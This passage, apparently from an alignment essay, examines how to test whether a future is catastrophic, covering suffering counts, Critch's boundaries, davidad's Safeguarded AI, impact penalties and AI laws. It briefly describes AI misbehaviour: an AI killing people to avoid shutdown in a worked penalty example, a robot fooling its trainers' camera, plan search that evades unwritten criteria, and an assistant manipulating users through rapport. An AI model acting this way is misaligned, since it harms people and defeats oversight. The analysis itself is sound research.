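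In MacAskill's main illustration, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, but a surviving future achieves only 10 per cent of the best feasible value. Guaranteeing survival would add 0.2 × 10 = 2 points out of a hundred. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 90 = 72 points, which is 36 times as much. MacAskill says the figures are close to his own views. He doesn't conclude that improving surviving futures should come first, since it is probably harder than preventing extinction.

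Whether a surviving future worth 10 is a catastrophe depends on what it is compared with. On these figures, the expected value of the future today is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so a future worth 10 is slightly better than expected and loses no expected value. But it is worth 90 per cent less than the best feasible future. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already noticed that Bostrom's definition compares humanity's prospects with its most optimistic potential, so failing to achieve something wonderful counts as a catastrophe in itself.

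Calling a future a catastrophe because it falls far short of the best feasible one would make the word useless for ruling out the worst futures. MacAskill describes a "common-sense utopia", a society like today's but with plenty of what people want and without its most glaring flaws, and suggests that it might fall far short of the best feasible future. People living there would be astonished to hear it called a catastrophe. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against imagining that futures with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value must be barren or hollow. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses "existential catastrophe" only for futures of near-zero value.

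The figure of 10 per cent also depends on a value procedure. MacAskill says that his argument doesn't require moral realism, because an antirealist can replace the "correct" moral view with the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection, which is a form of extrapolation. The common-sense utopia might score 90 per cent under a synthesis of what people want now, since it contains most of those things. People would therefore have to agree much more about procedures to accept that a surviving future could lose most of its value than to accept that nuclear war would be a disaster.

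MacAskill hopes to avoid committing himself to any one vision of the future. He proposes that people aim for "viatopia", a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. But he expects viatopia to have, among other features, a very low level of existential risk, so Cremer and Kemp's objection to the Long Reflection applies here too. People would have to know which outcomes are existential catastrophes before they could tell whether they had reached viatopia.

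The scale also has a problem at the bottom, where a future may have negative value. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, each greater than zero and at most one. Five factors of 0.6 each give the future only about 8 per cent of its possible value, even though nothing has gone very badly wrong. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticises the model because their product cannot be negative, whereas a surviving civilisation could easily do more harm than good, for example by spreading suffering wildlife across the universe or denying digital minds any moral consideration.

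MacAskill says that risks of astronomical suffering might be the top priority for people with certain values. But he classifies such futures as failures of Flourishing, so the world of hidden torture counts as one in which humanity survives. If an existential catastrophe is a future worth about zero, the definition excludes a world worth −100. It would have to include every future worth less than zero as well, and someone would still have to find the victims before scoring that world at −100.

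## Suffering, boundaries and damage as tests of catastrophe

Nobody can measure lost expected value directly. A programmer who wants an AI to stop short of catastrophe, or a legislator who wants to hold its developer accountable, needs a test that people can check without first agreeing about the value of the future. An observable test is a criterion for catastrophe stated in terms of features such as deaths or suffering rather than people's values. The rule about a billion killings is one example. Other tests are based on suffering, intrusions on people's bodies and minds, how much an AI's actions change what it can do, or the damage an incident causes.

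### Looking for suffering

In his reply to Armstrong, Kaj Sotala suggested checking worlds for immense amounts of suffering, which leaves open how to add suffering up. If 8 billion people now suffer 2 units each on some scale, the total is 16 billion units. A future with 800 billion people who suffer 1 unit each contains fifty times as much suffering, although each person suffers half as much. An average, by contrast, can hide extreme suffering. If a billion people are in torment at 100 units each and another 999 billion suffer nothing, the average is only 0.1 units. It would be better to count the beings whose suffering passes some extreme level and raise the alarm if there are more than, say, a million.

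Someone still has to decide which beings to count. The test classifies the world of hidden torture as a catastrophe only if simulated people count. Someone also has to find a sign of suffering that an inspector can detect, since nobody observes another being's pain directly.

One of Armstrong's readers described a world in which such signs would fail badly. It contains suffering infinitely worse than anything on Earth, but only in animals and in people who can't speak, such as young children and patients just before death. The pain might paralyse speech or leave no memory. This world would look almost exactly like the real one, so an inspector who relied on what people report would find nothing wrong. The reader added that people might already be living in it.

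The same reader asked whether pain has a maximum intensity. If it does, an inspector could work out the most suffering a computer could contain from the number of minds it could run. If it doesn't, a single mind could suffer more than a planet of ordinary victims, and searching for large numbers of victims would be the wrong approach.

Armstrong objects that a superintelligence could hide the suffering. This objection is serious, but it also applies to a full theory of human values, so it isn't a reason to prefer one. Such a theory includes an aversion to torment, so anyone who checks a world against it also has to find the victims.

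The worse limitation is that some terrible worlds contain no suffering. Under this test, painless extinction is not a catastrophe, and neither is the conditioned society, whose members are content. The disputed alteration is not one either, unless the people who find it repugnant are in anguish about it.

### Boundaries between people and the world

Killing someone painlessly in their sleep still intrudes on them. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks game theory and related fields have neglected the boundaries that living things maintain. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a digital firewall and a national border. He holds that such boundaries are more than a matter of opinion, because they separate regions that affect each other less than they affect themselves.

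In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch tries to define the boundary of an organism as an approximate version of what statisticians call a Markov blanket, a layer that carries all the influence between what is inside it and what is outside. He divides the world at each moment t into four parts:

- the organism's insides, V;
- the active part of its boundary, A, through which it affects the world, such as the hands;
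- the passive part of its boundary, P, through which the world affects it, such as the ears;
- everything else, E.

The amount of outside influence that gets past the boundary at that moment is

Mut(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1}; E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t).

Mut stands for mutual information, which here measures how much knowing about the outside world helps someone predict the organism's next state when they already know the state of the organism and its boundary. Suppose a bullet is about to hit a man in the back. An observer who knew everything about his body and senses, but nothing about the bullet, couldn't predict the wound, so the bullet scores highly as an intrusion.

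A lie scores differently because it reaches the man through his ears, which are part of the passive boundary. Once the observer knows what his ears are receiving, knowing about the liar adds nothing. The measure therefore treats a lie like any other speech, and it would treat a conditioned society the same way if all the conditioning arrived through lessons and slogans. One critic has likewise complained that boundaries, as a safety test, can't separate the mental influences people want from the ones they don't.

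Another problem with the formula is that mutual information depends on the probabilities of different histories, which somebody has to supply. If a model assigns probability 1 to everyone dying tonight, learning about the poison in the air does not improve the prediction, so the measured intrusion is zero. A natural remedy is to ask what would have happened without the poison. One researcher who studied Critch's measure concluded, for a related reason, that boundaries should be defined in terms of causes and interventions. It is also unclear how to track something that moves. If a grasshopper might hop left or right, no fixed set of places is its boundary. Even so, some researchers think Markov blankets are the right starting point.

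### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

David Dalrymple, the researcher who goes by davidad, has the most ambitious plan for using boundaries. Writing as davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), he proposes the "deontic sufficiency hypothesis". ("Deontic" refers to what is permitted or forbidden.) The hypothesis is that some set of features of possible histories meets all of the following conditions:

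1. People can understand the features.
2. Each feature has a score of zero or less.
3. If all the scores are near zero, people can be reasonably confident that humanity is very likely to be safe from an existential catastrophe.
4. Technology within the reach of science can very probably bring all the scores to zero.

Davidad is looking for a formal property Q that limits some of the worst things and guarantees a minimum of good ones, such as everyone having the resources for at least their previous standard of living. He doesn't aim to implement coherent extrapolated volition, and he thinks people's informal ways of judging outcomes are buggy and inconsistent. He compares his approach to the development of law, in which fixed lines around definitely bad acts seem to have done much to reduce them.

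The post *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, which davidad endorsed, collects his statements about what Q might be. He expects it to lie somewhere in this chain:

all principles that humanity's CEV would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone.

He calls the gap between the two ends vast. His optimism about finding something in it comes largely from progress that Critch and Scott Garrabrant, another AI researcher, had made towards a formal account of boundaries. He has also described an AI that would act as a night watchman, protecting its citizens and doing nothing else. Let b_i be how badly someone has violated citizen i's boundaries, and r_i how far that citizen falls short of a basic share of natural resources. Both are negative for a violation or shortfall and zero otherwise. The night watchman tries to maximise

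U = the lowest b_i or r_i of any citizen.

Because U depends on the worst-off citizen, the night watchman can't sacrifice one person to make a million others more comfortable. But if one citizen is at −5 and nothing can help them, the night watchman has no reason to stop everyone else from falling to −5, because U stays the same. Adding up the violations would fix this but bring back trade-offs between people.

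A boundary test catches painless extinction, since killing people destroys their boundaries whether or not it hurts. It can also catch hidden torture, but only if simulated people count as citizens. Davidad says the citizens may include AIs, which suggests he would be willing to count simulated people too. The test would leave out some harms. Davidad says boundaries could justify protecting people from violence and pandemics, but probably not from cancer, because cancer grows inside the boundary.

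The first arrow in davidad's chain requires everything people would endorse on reflection to be compatible with Q, so Q can't forbid surgery, even though a surgeon cuts through the skin. Presumably an intrusion is acceptable if the person consents, but then the test needs an account of consent. Spizzirri's assistant shows how hard that is to give, because its users approve whatever it suggests once it has built rapport with them. National borders raise the same kind of question, because many people don't think a refugee who crosses one has wronged anybody.

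*Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* includes a more general doubt that any finite list of prohibitions would be enough. Nobody has tested the hypothesis or the doubt on a detailed candidate for Q, so both are still conjectures.

Davidad went on to lead Safeguarded AI, a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build support for allowing powerful AI to act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that he dropped a plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected. He put more effort into general tools for proving properties of software and other systems.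 His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, he has since become a technical adviser.

In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, the programme's current director, sets out its aims as of May 2026. Her example of a safety specification is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. She doesn't use Critch's boundaries, and she leaves it to the people affected to deliberate about which risks are acceptable. She hopes that the resulting specifications will be close to "what affected publics would endorse on reflection", which is an extrapolation of people's values, applied to one power grid or medical device at a time. The programme, which ends in 2027, may therefore produce much better tools for checking whether a system meets a specification without showing whether a few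 simple features are enough for humanity's safety.

### Penalising large effects

An impact measure tries to keep an AI from changing too much, whatever it is working on. One of the best known is attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli developed. Besides its main task, the AI has a set of auxiliary goals, which can be arbitrary. It doesn't pursue them, but it loses reward for any action that changes how well it could. If R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in situation s, Q_i(s, a) is how well the AI could then achieve auxiliary goal i, and ∅ is doing nothing, its new reward is

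R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × (|Q_1(s, a) − Q_1(s, ∅)| + … + |Q_n(s, a) − Q_n(s, ∅)|) / (Q_1(s, ∅) + … + Q_n(s, ∅)).

The number λ sets how cautious the AI is. The formula is meant to reduce the AI's reward both when it loses options by breaking things and when it gains them by seizing power. It contains no term for people or their values, and in small grid-based worlds it prevented several kinds of damage even with randomly chosen auxiliary goals.

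Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and if the AI does nothing, it can still score 10 on one and 20 on the other. Seizing a power station would earn a task reward of 0.6 but raise the score it could reach on the second goal to 50. With λ at 1, the penalty is 30/30 = 1, so the total is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. Doing nothing gives 0 if it earns no task reward, so the AI leaves the power station alone.

Suppose the AI could complete the same task by painlessly killing everyone, and that people would otherwise have a 20 per cent chance of switching it off for good. Killing them raises its chance of survival from 0.8 to 1, so both figures rise by a quarter, to 12.5 and 25. The penalty is 7.5/30 = 0.25, which leaves a reward of 0.35. Raising λ to 3 would reduce the total to −0.15, and the AI would not kill them. But if nobody could have switched the AI off or otherwise affected its goals, the penalty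 would be zero for any value of λ. The penalty therefore discourages killing people only to the extent that their deaths would change what the AI can do.

Hidden torture might also escape the penalty if the computers that run it have no other effect on the AI's abilities. Creating the conditioned society is more likely to be penalized, because people who obey an AI give it power. But the measure compares the AI's actions with doing nothing, so an AI that watched such a society develop without its help would lose no reward.

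### Does a "large" effect depend on what people value?

In 2021 Armstrong argued against building a generally safe AI first and adding human values later. His example was Yudkowsky's task of putting two strawberries on a plate that are identical at the cellular but not the molecular level, without destroying the world. An AI powerful enough to do this would inevitably affect the world. People want it to avoid large or dangerous effects, but Armstrong said that human values define what counts as "large" and "dangerous".

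Armstrong imagined an AI that notices it has shifted the Earth's mass slightly, which will move the planets noticeably within a billion years. Killing every human being would displace trivially little mass by comparison, but the AI should not kill them to put the planets back. Almost any action also changes the weather and which people meet and have children. He thought that people are indifferent to most such changes but care intensely about some that are physically much smaller.

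Attainable utility preservation partly answers this, because it doesn't measure mass. A planet that moves in a billion years may make no difference to what the AI can achieve, in which case the AI receives no penalty. But Armstrong also imagined that the AI makes the strawberries with swarms of tiny robots, and must then decide which people, if any, may use the robots. Its own abilities could be much the same whatever it decides, while the consequences for everybody else would be very different.

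Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted that "large" and "dangerous" depend on human values, but thought this a very weak conclusion. He argued that any superintelligent AI will know a lot about human values, as the language model GPT-3 already did, possibly more than Shah himself. Designers don't necessarily have to build in all of those values, including people's views on exotic philosophical cases, because an AI could behave as a well-motivated personal assistant would and ask when it isn't sure.

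Armstrong raised a harder case, in which an AI realises that its actions will determine which of two designs for another powerful AI people deploy, and both designs will lead to a world without precedent. Shah answered that the AI should explain the likely consequences of each and let the human choose. If it can predict that the choice will depend on the order of its questions, it should ask the human how to present them. If that doesn't settle the matter, it can pick at random or take an average. This is reasonable for most decisions an assistant makes, but for the disputed alteration, a random choice gives an even chance of altering every human mind in a way that half of humanity finds repugnant.

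Another participant proposed an AI that makes cups of tea, avoids anything people would find even borderline unacceptable, and leaves doubtful choices to its supervisor. Armstrong replied that even making a cup of tea involves trade-offs, and that an AI that knew enough to judge them all would already be almost fully aligned. The participant answered that an AI could watch a lot of YouTube videos, learn which actions people widely regard as uncontroversial, and keep to those. The participant added that more complicated norms would take more videos to learn, but that making the AI want to follow them would be no harder.

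The disagreement here is partly about what counts as close. Someone can know that a guest would hate to have the kitchen burnt down to make a cup of tea without knowing the guest's views on population ethics. As Armstrong says, this is knowledge of human values, but it doesn't include a ranking of strange futures. In ordinary life, Shah's approach needs far less than a full procedure for establishing values, but Armstrong's objection gets stronger as the AI's choices become less ordinary.

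Shah conceded that full knowledge of human values would help in one case where an AI that merely tries to do what its user wants would not. In this case, described by the forum writer Wei Dai, someone demands resources and threatens to create vast numbers of suffering simulated people if he doesn't get them. A victim who knew that happy lives can make up for suffering ones could keep the resources and use them to create more than enough happy people, but a victim who wasn't sure would not have this defence.

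### Deaths, injuries and dollars

Lawmakers have settled for cruder measures. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, defines a "catastrophic risk" partly by numbers. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage to property or loss of it, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve one of three things:

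- expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- escape from the control of the model's developer or user.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar definition of "critical harm". That version required the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least a billion dollars in damages. The harm had to be caused or materially enabled through such a weapon or through certain criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

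These numbers are practical because a court can apply them. Nobody has to decide how many dollars a life is worth, because deaths and damage have separate limits. But harms that fall just under both limits don't qualify, even if their combined total is large. An accident that kills 45 people and destroys 900 million dollars' worth of property falls short of California's figures, and so do a hundred separate incidents with 40 deaths each, although together they kill 4,000 people.

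Either law would cover an AI that kills everyone painlessly, but neither would be likely to cover the hidden torture of simulated minds, because the law doesn't treat them as people. The conditioned society could arise without death, physical injury or property damage. A court might have to decide whether changing someone's mind against their will is a serious injury, and the numbers in the statutes wouldn't help it decide.

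The laws also count many events far less bad than a hellworld, such as a theft of two billion dollars, from which people would recover. Such broad definitions make sense given their purpose. In California, for instance, a large developer must publish how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and it would be far too late to require this once humanity was in danger of extinction.

| Test | Painless extinction | Hidden torture | Contented conditioning | Disputed alteration | The unfamiliar world |
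|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme suffering | Misses it | Catches it if inspectors find the victims and count them | Misses it | Misses it unless it causes anguish | Lets it through unless people there suffer |
| Boundaries | Catches it | Catches it if simulated people are citizens | Misses it if the conditioning works through the senses | Catches it if the change bypasses the senses | Depends on how people get there |
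| Change in the AI's abilities | Catches it if people could have affected the AI's goals | Probably misses it | Catches it if the AI brings it about and gains power | Depends on whether the AI gains or loses power | Depends on the AI's part in it |
| Legal damage limits | Catch it | Probably miss it | Miss it | Unclear | Let it through unless getting there causes enough damage |

### A safe condition is not a definition of harm

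A test can be useful without defining catastrophe, so missing some of these worlds is not always a fault. Let B be the set of all worlds that violate human values. A complete definition of a violation picks out exactly the worlds in B. An alarm picks out only worlds in B, but may miss some. A safe condition picks out only worlds outside B, but may miss some of those too.

The rule about a billion killings is meant to be a sufficient test for something terrible having happened, so a future could pass it and still be catastrophic. Davidad's property Q is supposed to be sufficient for safety, at least from existential catastrophe, so a future that lacks it might still be very good.

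Mistaking an alarm for a safe condition is dangerous when an AI is searching for plans. Suppose designers set an alarm for every terrible thing they can think of and tell the AI to find the best plan that sets off none of them. One of Armstrong's readers warned in 2021 that such a search would find plans that meet every written criterion and violate the unwritten ones. A truly safe condition doesn't have this weakness, because every plan that meets it is acceptable, however hard the AI searches.

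Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims that any attempt to specify harm completely must fail. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or not, and S the classification that a system's specification gives. H(O) is the entropy of O, which measures in bits how uncertain someone is about whether a situation is harmful before consulting the specification. Young's central theorem is that when harm is defined outside the system,

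Mut(O; S) < H(O),

so the specification never removes all the uncertainty. Young offers a proof sketch with two steps. The true classification is external to the system, so it contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would have to contain all of that information, which is a contradiction.

The first step assumes what Young is trying to prove. A photocopy is external to the original page but can still contain every word of it. Suppose worlds A, B, C and D are equally likely, and only C and D are harmful. Then H(O) is 1 bit. A specification that marks C and D as harmful provides exactly 1 bit of information about O, wherever the truth about harm came from. Finding such a specification for the real world might be very hard, but the theorem doesn't show that it is impossible.

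Young also suggests measuring a system's safety by the ratio Mut(O; S)/H(O), where a higher ratio means better alignment. The four worlds show why this ratio is a poor measure of safety.

| Specification | Worlds it permits | Ratio | Harmful worlds it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | A and B | 1 | None |
| Cautious | A only | 0.31 | None |
| Reversed | C and D | 1 | Both |

The cautious specification carries less than a third of the information, yet it never permits a harmful world. The reversed specification labels every harmful world safe and every safe world harmful, but it gets a perfect ratio because anyone who knew about the reversal could recover the correct labels. Mutual information measures how well one classification predicts another, so the ratio doesn't show whether a specification is safe to act on.

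Another of Young's arguments rests on the ambiguity of the word "harm", which might mean physical injury, emotional distress or economic damage. If people are equally likely to mean each of these, the meaning has an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. But this uncertainty needn't affect whether a particular act is harmful. Torturing a shopkeeper until her business collapses is harmful in all three senses.

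Young is more convincing about medical triage. If a doctor can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries, it can be unclear which choice does less harm, even when the doctor knows exactly how each patient would fare. If there is no fact about which choice does less harm, no specification can capture it. Young recommends that AI systems recognise this uncertainty and act cautiously. This is good advice, but it doesn't depend on the theorem, since a safe condition has roughly the same purpose.

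If designers rely on a safe condition, an AI may be allowed to do very little. When a critic raised this with davidad, he agreed that the most likely way for his plan to fail is that the AI does nothing. He thought designers could still specify some valuable jobs, such as having robots install solar panels. The robots would have to do this without hurting animals or permanently altering existing buildings, and could speak to people only from a strict script. He admitted that such jobs would not end the period in which powerful AI threatens humanity. He also thought that, until someone fully solves the alignment problem, very capable systems should influence people's minds only through the results of work that people have agreed to.

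The other difficulty is knowing that a condition is safe. Davidad accepts that people could gain confidence in a formal specification only through some informal process of judgement. They would imagine futures that meet it and ask whether any of them is terrible. They would need to consider the conditioned society, where nobody breaks anyone's skin, everyone has enough to live on, and the conditioning may arrive entirely through the eyes and ears. They can't determine by measuring boundaries whether such a society is a catastrophe. If they decide that it is, they will have to add a feature to the specification to rule it out.

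## Must a violation of human values be explainable?

People can check a specification by imagining futures that meet it, but only if they can see what is wrong with the terrible ones or someone can explain it to them. Armstrong's second claim is that an honest adviser who knew enough could always explain it, at least in outline. If he is right, such an adviser could warn people away from any hellworld, even one that looked attractive.

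### Describing, summarising and convincing

Describing a world in full, summarising why it is bad, and convincing someone that it is bad are three different tasks.

Nobody can fully describe a world because, as one of Armstrong's readers pointed out, a complete description wouldn't fit inside a part of that world. People also have limited time to listen. Someone who listened to speech for sixteen hours a day for eighty years would hear about four billion words, few enough to fit on a memory card. Armstrong argues that only a finite number of things can be described to people, and far fewer without changing their values. He therefore thinks an AI could make a hellworld too complex to describe, and he sees no reason to think that all indescribable worlds are good.

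Yet the reason a world is bad may fit into one sentence, such as "hidden computers are torturing a trillion people." This leaves out nearly everything about the victims, but those details aren't needed to see the problem. Charlie Steiner's *Goodhart* (2021), a post about how AI systems might learn human values, mentions a robot that people were trying to train to pick up a ball. It fooled them by putting its hand between the ball and the camera, a trick that worked well but takes only a few words to expose.

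Convincing people is a separate matter, because they can disbelieve a correct summary or believe a false one. Armstrong sets this problem aside by assuming a trustworthy adviser whose statements always increase people's understanding. He also says little about who has to understand, though the inhabitants of a world may need a different summary from the people deciding whether to create it.

### Getting the reason from the procedure

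Armstrong starts from the premise that human values derive from people. There must then be some procedure that leads from facts about people to a judgment about a world, and an adviser who knows it can name the value that the world violates and the part of the procedure that produced this value. Armstrong finds it hard to see how a world could be against *our* values if a superintelligent adviser can't indicate even roughly which value it violates.

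The argument works well for a synthesis, which adds up separate preferences. The conditioned society scored −51.2 once the synthesis included a wish to be free rather than comfortable, the sum of +9.6 for freedom from suffering, −51.2 for individuality and −9.6 for personal growth. An adviser could say that the society goes against people's wish for individuality, and that this wish counts for so much because they would rather be free than comfortable. People could understand this without seeing the arithmetic.

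Armstrong's claim about explanation relies on his earlier claim that hellworlds make sense only relative to a procedure. When a reader asked whether an adviser could also describe what is wrong with any plan that isn't corrigible, his answer was similarly conditional: "Given some definition of corrigibility, yes."

Even with a procedure, a low score may have no main cause. Suppose a world does slightly badly on ten thousand preferences, each contributing −0.006 to its score. The total is −60, below the threshold of −50, but if the adviser listed a hundred of these preferences, they would account for only −0.6. The adviser could truthfully say that the world is a little wrong in thousands of ways, but every example would sound trivial, and people might not see why they should reject it.

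A procedure may also have no steps that people can follow. A few months after his post on hellworlds, Armstrong (2019) considered how an AI might act well on an imperfect account of human values in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*. In the discussion below the post, he compared the line between acceptable and unacceptable worlds to the lines that image-recognition networks draw between cats and dogs. The AI would form its own concepts from human examples, and people couldn't know where its boundaries lay. An adviser could then report that the network had classified a world as unacceptable, but couldn't explain the classification in steps that people could follow.

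In the same post, Armstrong says he has argued that an indescribable hellworld can't exist. His argument supports only his weaker original claim, that some hellworlds may be indescribable but an adviser could still summarise what is wrong with them.

### When a summary says too little

An adviser could always say "it's an indescribable hellworld", but Armstrong grants that this is a summary only in a trivial sense. It gives no reason why the world is bad. People who trust the adviser may still stay away, but one reader observed that this depends entirely on whether anyone can be that trustworthy. The reader suggested mathematical proof as a better model. A proof selects from a formal system the information that shows a result is true, and a summary of a hellworld might likewise select the facts that show it is bad.

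Armstrong wants more than a bare verdict that a plan violates human values, but he doesn't require a proof. He accepts that people may be unable to describe their values now, especially if those values come from extrapolation. Yudkowsky's cheesecakes, which only people's distant future selves would prize, are a good test of Armstrong's standard. If a plan would destroy them all, an adviser could name the value and add that it appears only after people have grown up much farther together. That would meet the standard, and people would know what to protect, but they still wouldn't understand why losing the cheesecakes was so bad.

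Conversely, an adviser may be able to give a useful warning without being able to name the value at stake. Armstrong imagines a robot crossing a room full of objects. Its designers penalise it for running over a baby, so it avoids the baby and crushes some vases, which they also valued. Suppose people care about one in three of the objects but first estimate one in twelve. As the accidents continue, they raise their estimate to one in nine and then stop at one in six. The robot can see that they keep underestimating, so it raises its own estimate to one in three. If its route would crush six unfamiliar objects, it could honestly warn people that they would probably regret losing about two of them, but it couldn't tell them which two or why.

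Armstrong also asks whether people could be uncertain about their values in a way that they can't imagine and no AI could model. He thinks this is far more likely than an indescribable hellworld. But the two possibilities are hard to separate, because an adviser can't report that a world violates a value if its model omits that value and doesn't allow for missing values.

### Steiner's defence and its mirror image

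The "no indescribable hellworld" hypothesis, as Demski (2020) calls it in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, holds that there is always some way to explain to a human why an option is bad. Demski doesn't think it is clearly true or clearly false, but he finds it a sensible conjecture because it is unclear what else violating "our values" could mean. His version demands more than Armstrong's. He wants the explanation to be a defeater, one that shows the proposal to be bad, so naming the cheesecakes might not be enough.

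Steiner defends the hypothesis by describing what a counterexample would be like. The world would be bad, but people would find nothing wrong with it at first, on closer examination, after thinking about it abstractly, or even after building tools to inspect it further.

Steiner connects such worlds with the open question argument, which the philosopher G. E. Moore made famous in 1903. Moore argued that whatever natural property someone proposes as the meaning of "good", such as being pleasant, people can still sensibly ask whether a thing with that property is good. He concluded that goodness is not the same as any natural property. Steiner replies that a question is open only if either answer is possible. If "good" is defined as whatever would satisfy all of human judgement, cleverness and reflection, the question stays open only if some possible world meets this standard and is still bad.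 That world would be an indescribable hellworld, and Steiner treats it as a reductio ad absurdum of Moore's argument.

A moral realist could accept that such worlds are possible, but a world that is bad in the realist's sense needn't violate human values. The greater weakness in Steiner's defence is how generous his standard is. If people may use any tools and reflect for as long as they like, the hypothesis is almost true by definition for anyone who derives human values by extrapolation. But real people have to decide about a plan by some date, and every inspection they ever carry out could miss a violation that would take them a million years to find.

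Steiner also holds the counterpart of the hypothesis for good worlds, that no world is secretly wonderful for reasons people could never grasp. He is answering the worry that judging the future by present preferences could prevent a utopia beyond human comprehension. He says that if a future is good, it is good for reasons that make sense to him, though he may need abstract thought, or tools whose reasoning he can follow, to see them. If the future still seems bad after that, the most likely explanation is that somebody made a mistake. The unfamiliar world could pass this test because an adviser can convey its merits given enough years, but a world whose merits no adviser could ever convey would fail.

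One critic thought this much too confident, and compared people to someone who can count fruit but can't recognise worms. She would think it idiotic to trade two wormy apples for a clean one, and would have to admit her mistake if she later learned about worms. The critic expects people to make many such admissions about the future. Steiner replied that ethics differs from physics. The laws of physics could be too complicated for any human mind because they exist independently of what people think. He thinks people change their ethical views because they live and grow, without discovering any objective truth.

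But someone who wants wholesome food may also misjudge a future because she hasn't noticed a fact about worms, even if her ethics are her own. The example is less damaging to Steiner if someone can teach this person what worms are, because she can then understand why the clean apple is good. The critic added that deciding worms are relevant is partly a change in values. If so, the explanation would have to change her values before she could accept it.

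In *Goodhart*, Steiner doubts that there is always a hidden answer to find. Several models of a person's preferences can fit the facts equally well but contradict one another in very strange worlds. He thinks the whole notion of human preferences breaks down there. He considers this bad and wants AI systems to avoid such worlds. A reader objected that sometimes every option is strange, because the future differs from the past.

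### Bad art and silent pain

Armstrong's reader who couldn't explain in formal language why some art is bad was asking for a very strict kind of explanation. A teacher can also explain art by playing a passage twice or hanging two paintings side by side, and an adviser could similarly show people an ordinary day in a bad world. This is harder when the fault lies in the whole. A novel can be tedious without containing a single bad page, and people usually discover this by reading it. Nobody can live through an entire history to discover that it is pointless, but a critic could tell people that nothing in it leads anywhere. The example shows that an explanation needn't be a formal argument, so it doesn't refute the hypothesis.

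The same reader imagined a world of unbearable pain that nobody can report, and Armstrong answered, "But you've just described it to us". He was right that the value can be explained, since anyone can understand what would be wrong with such a world. But the description doesn't tell people whether they live in one. If the pain left no trace that any instrument could detect, an honest adviser would tell people that all was well. The hypothesis can survive this case only if the adviser knows everything relevant, including how every creature feels. Perhaps no machine that people could build could know that.

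### Truths that nobody can know

After this exchange, the reader complained that no example could succeed, because any example of an indescribable hellworld is a description of one. But the lack of examples proves very little. Nobody can point to a truth that no one will ever know, either, and there must be many. The number of birds over Rome when Julius Caesar died was either odd or even, and nobody will ever know which.

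The logician Frederic Fitch published a proof in 1963 that some truths can't be known at all, unless somebody at some time knows every truth. Write Kp for "somebody at some time knows that p", and let p be a truth that nobody ever knows. Then the following is also true:

p and not Kp.

If somebody knew the combined statement, they would know its first half, so Kp would be true. They would also know its second half, and since people can know only what is true, Kp would be false. This is a contradiction, so nobody can know the combined statement even though it is true.

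The same reasoning applies to explanations. Nobody can successfully explain to people both that their world is terrible and that nobody ever explains this to them. This usually doesn't refute the hypothesis, which requires only an explanation of why the world is terrible, because the lack of an explanation is rarely what makes it terrible. An exception would be a world that falls below the threshold only because its people are deceived forever. If an adviser told them, the deception would end and their history would be different. The adviser could still warn people beforehand, provided that they listened and the world never came about.

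Other truths might be beyond people because human minds can't represent them. Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, asks whether there are truths that creatures like us cannot, in principle, think or say. If there are, human values can still apply to them. People who want nobody to suffer don't make an exception for kinds of suffering they can't imagine. An adviser could tell them that some beings are suffering in a way no human could conceive. This would identify the value at stake, though it would barely describe the suffering. The case is harder if people can't represent the value either. It is difficult to see how such a value would be theirs, unless an extrapolation had assigned it to them.

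Armstrong's reader also compared hellworlds to Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can express true statements that it can't prove. The comparison is loose, because a stronger system can prove what a weaker one can't, and a summary of why a world is bad doesn't have to be a proof in any fixed system.

### Facts that take too long to check

People may understand exactly what an adviser is claiming and still be unable to check it if checking takes too many steps. Computer scientists study how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size, n. They usually treat a problem as manageable if this growth is polynomial, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. If each extra unit of size doubles the number of steps, the growth is exponential, and a problem of size 100 could take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, more than a million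 trillion trillion.

For some problems, an answer is hard to find but easy to check. It can take a long time to seat a hundred guests so that no enemies share a table, but anyone can quickly check a finished seating plan. Problems whose "yes" answers can be checked in polynomial time in this way form the class NP. If deciding whether a world is bad were a problem in NP, every hellworld would have a proof of its badness that people could check reasonably quickly.

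PSPACE is at least as large a class. It contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game of n moves. With two options at each of 100 moves, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to play the game, and the first player needs a reply to every move the opponent might make. Nobody knows how to write a short proof for every game of this kind.

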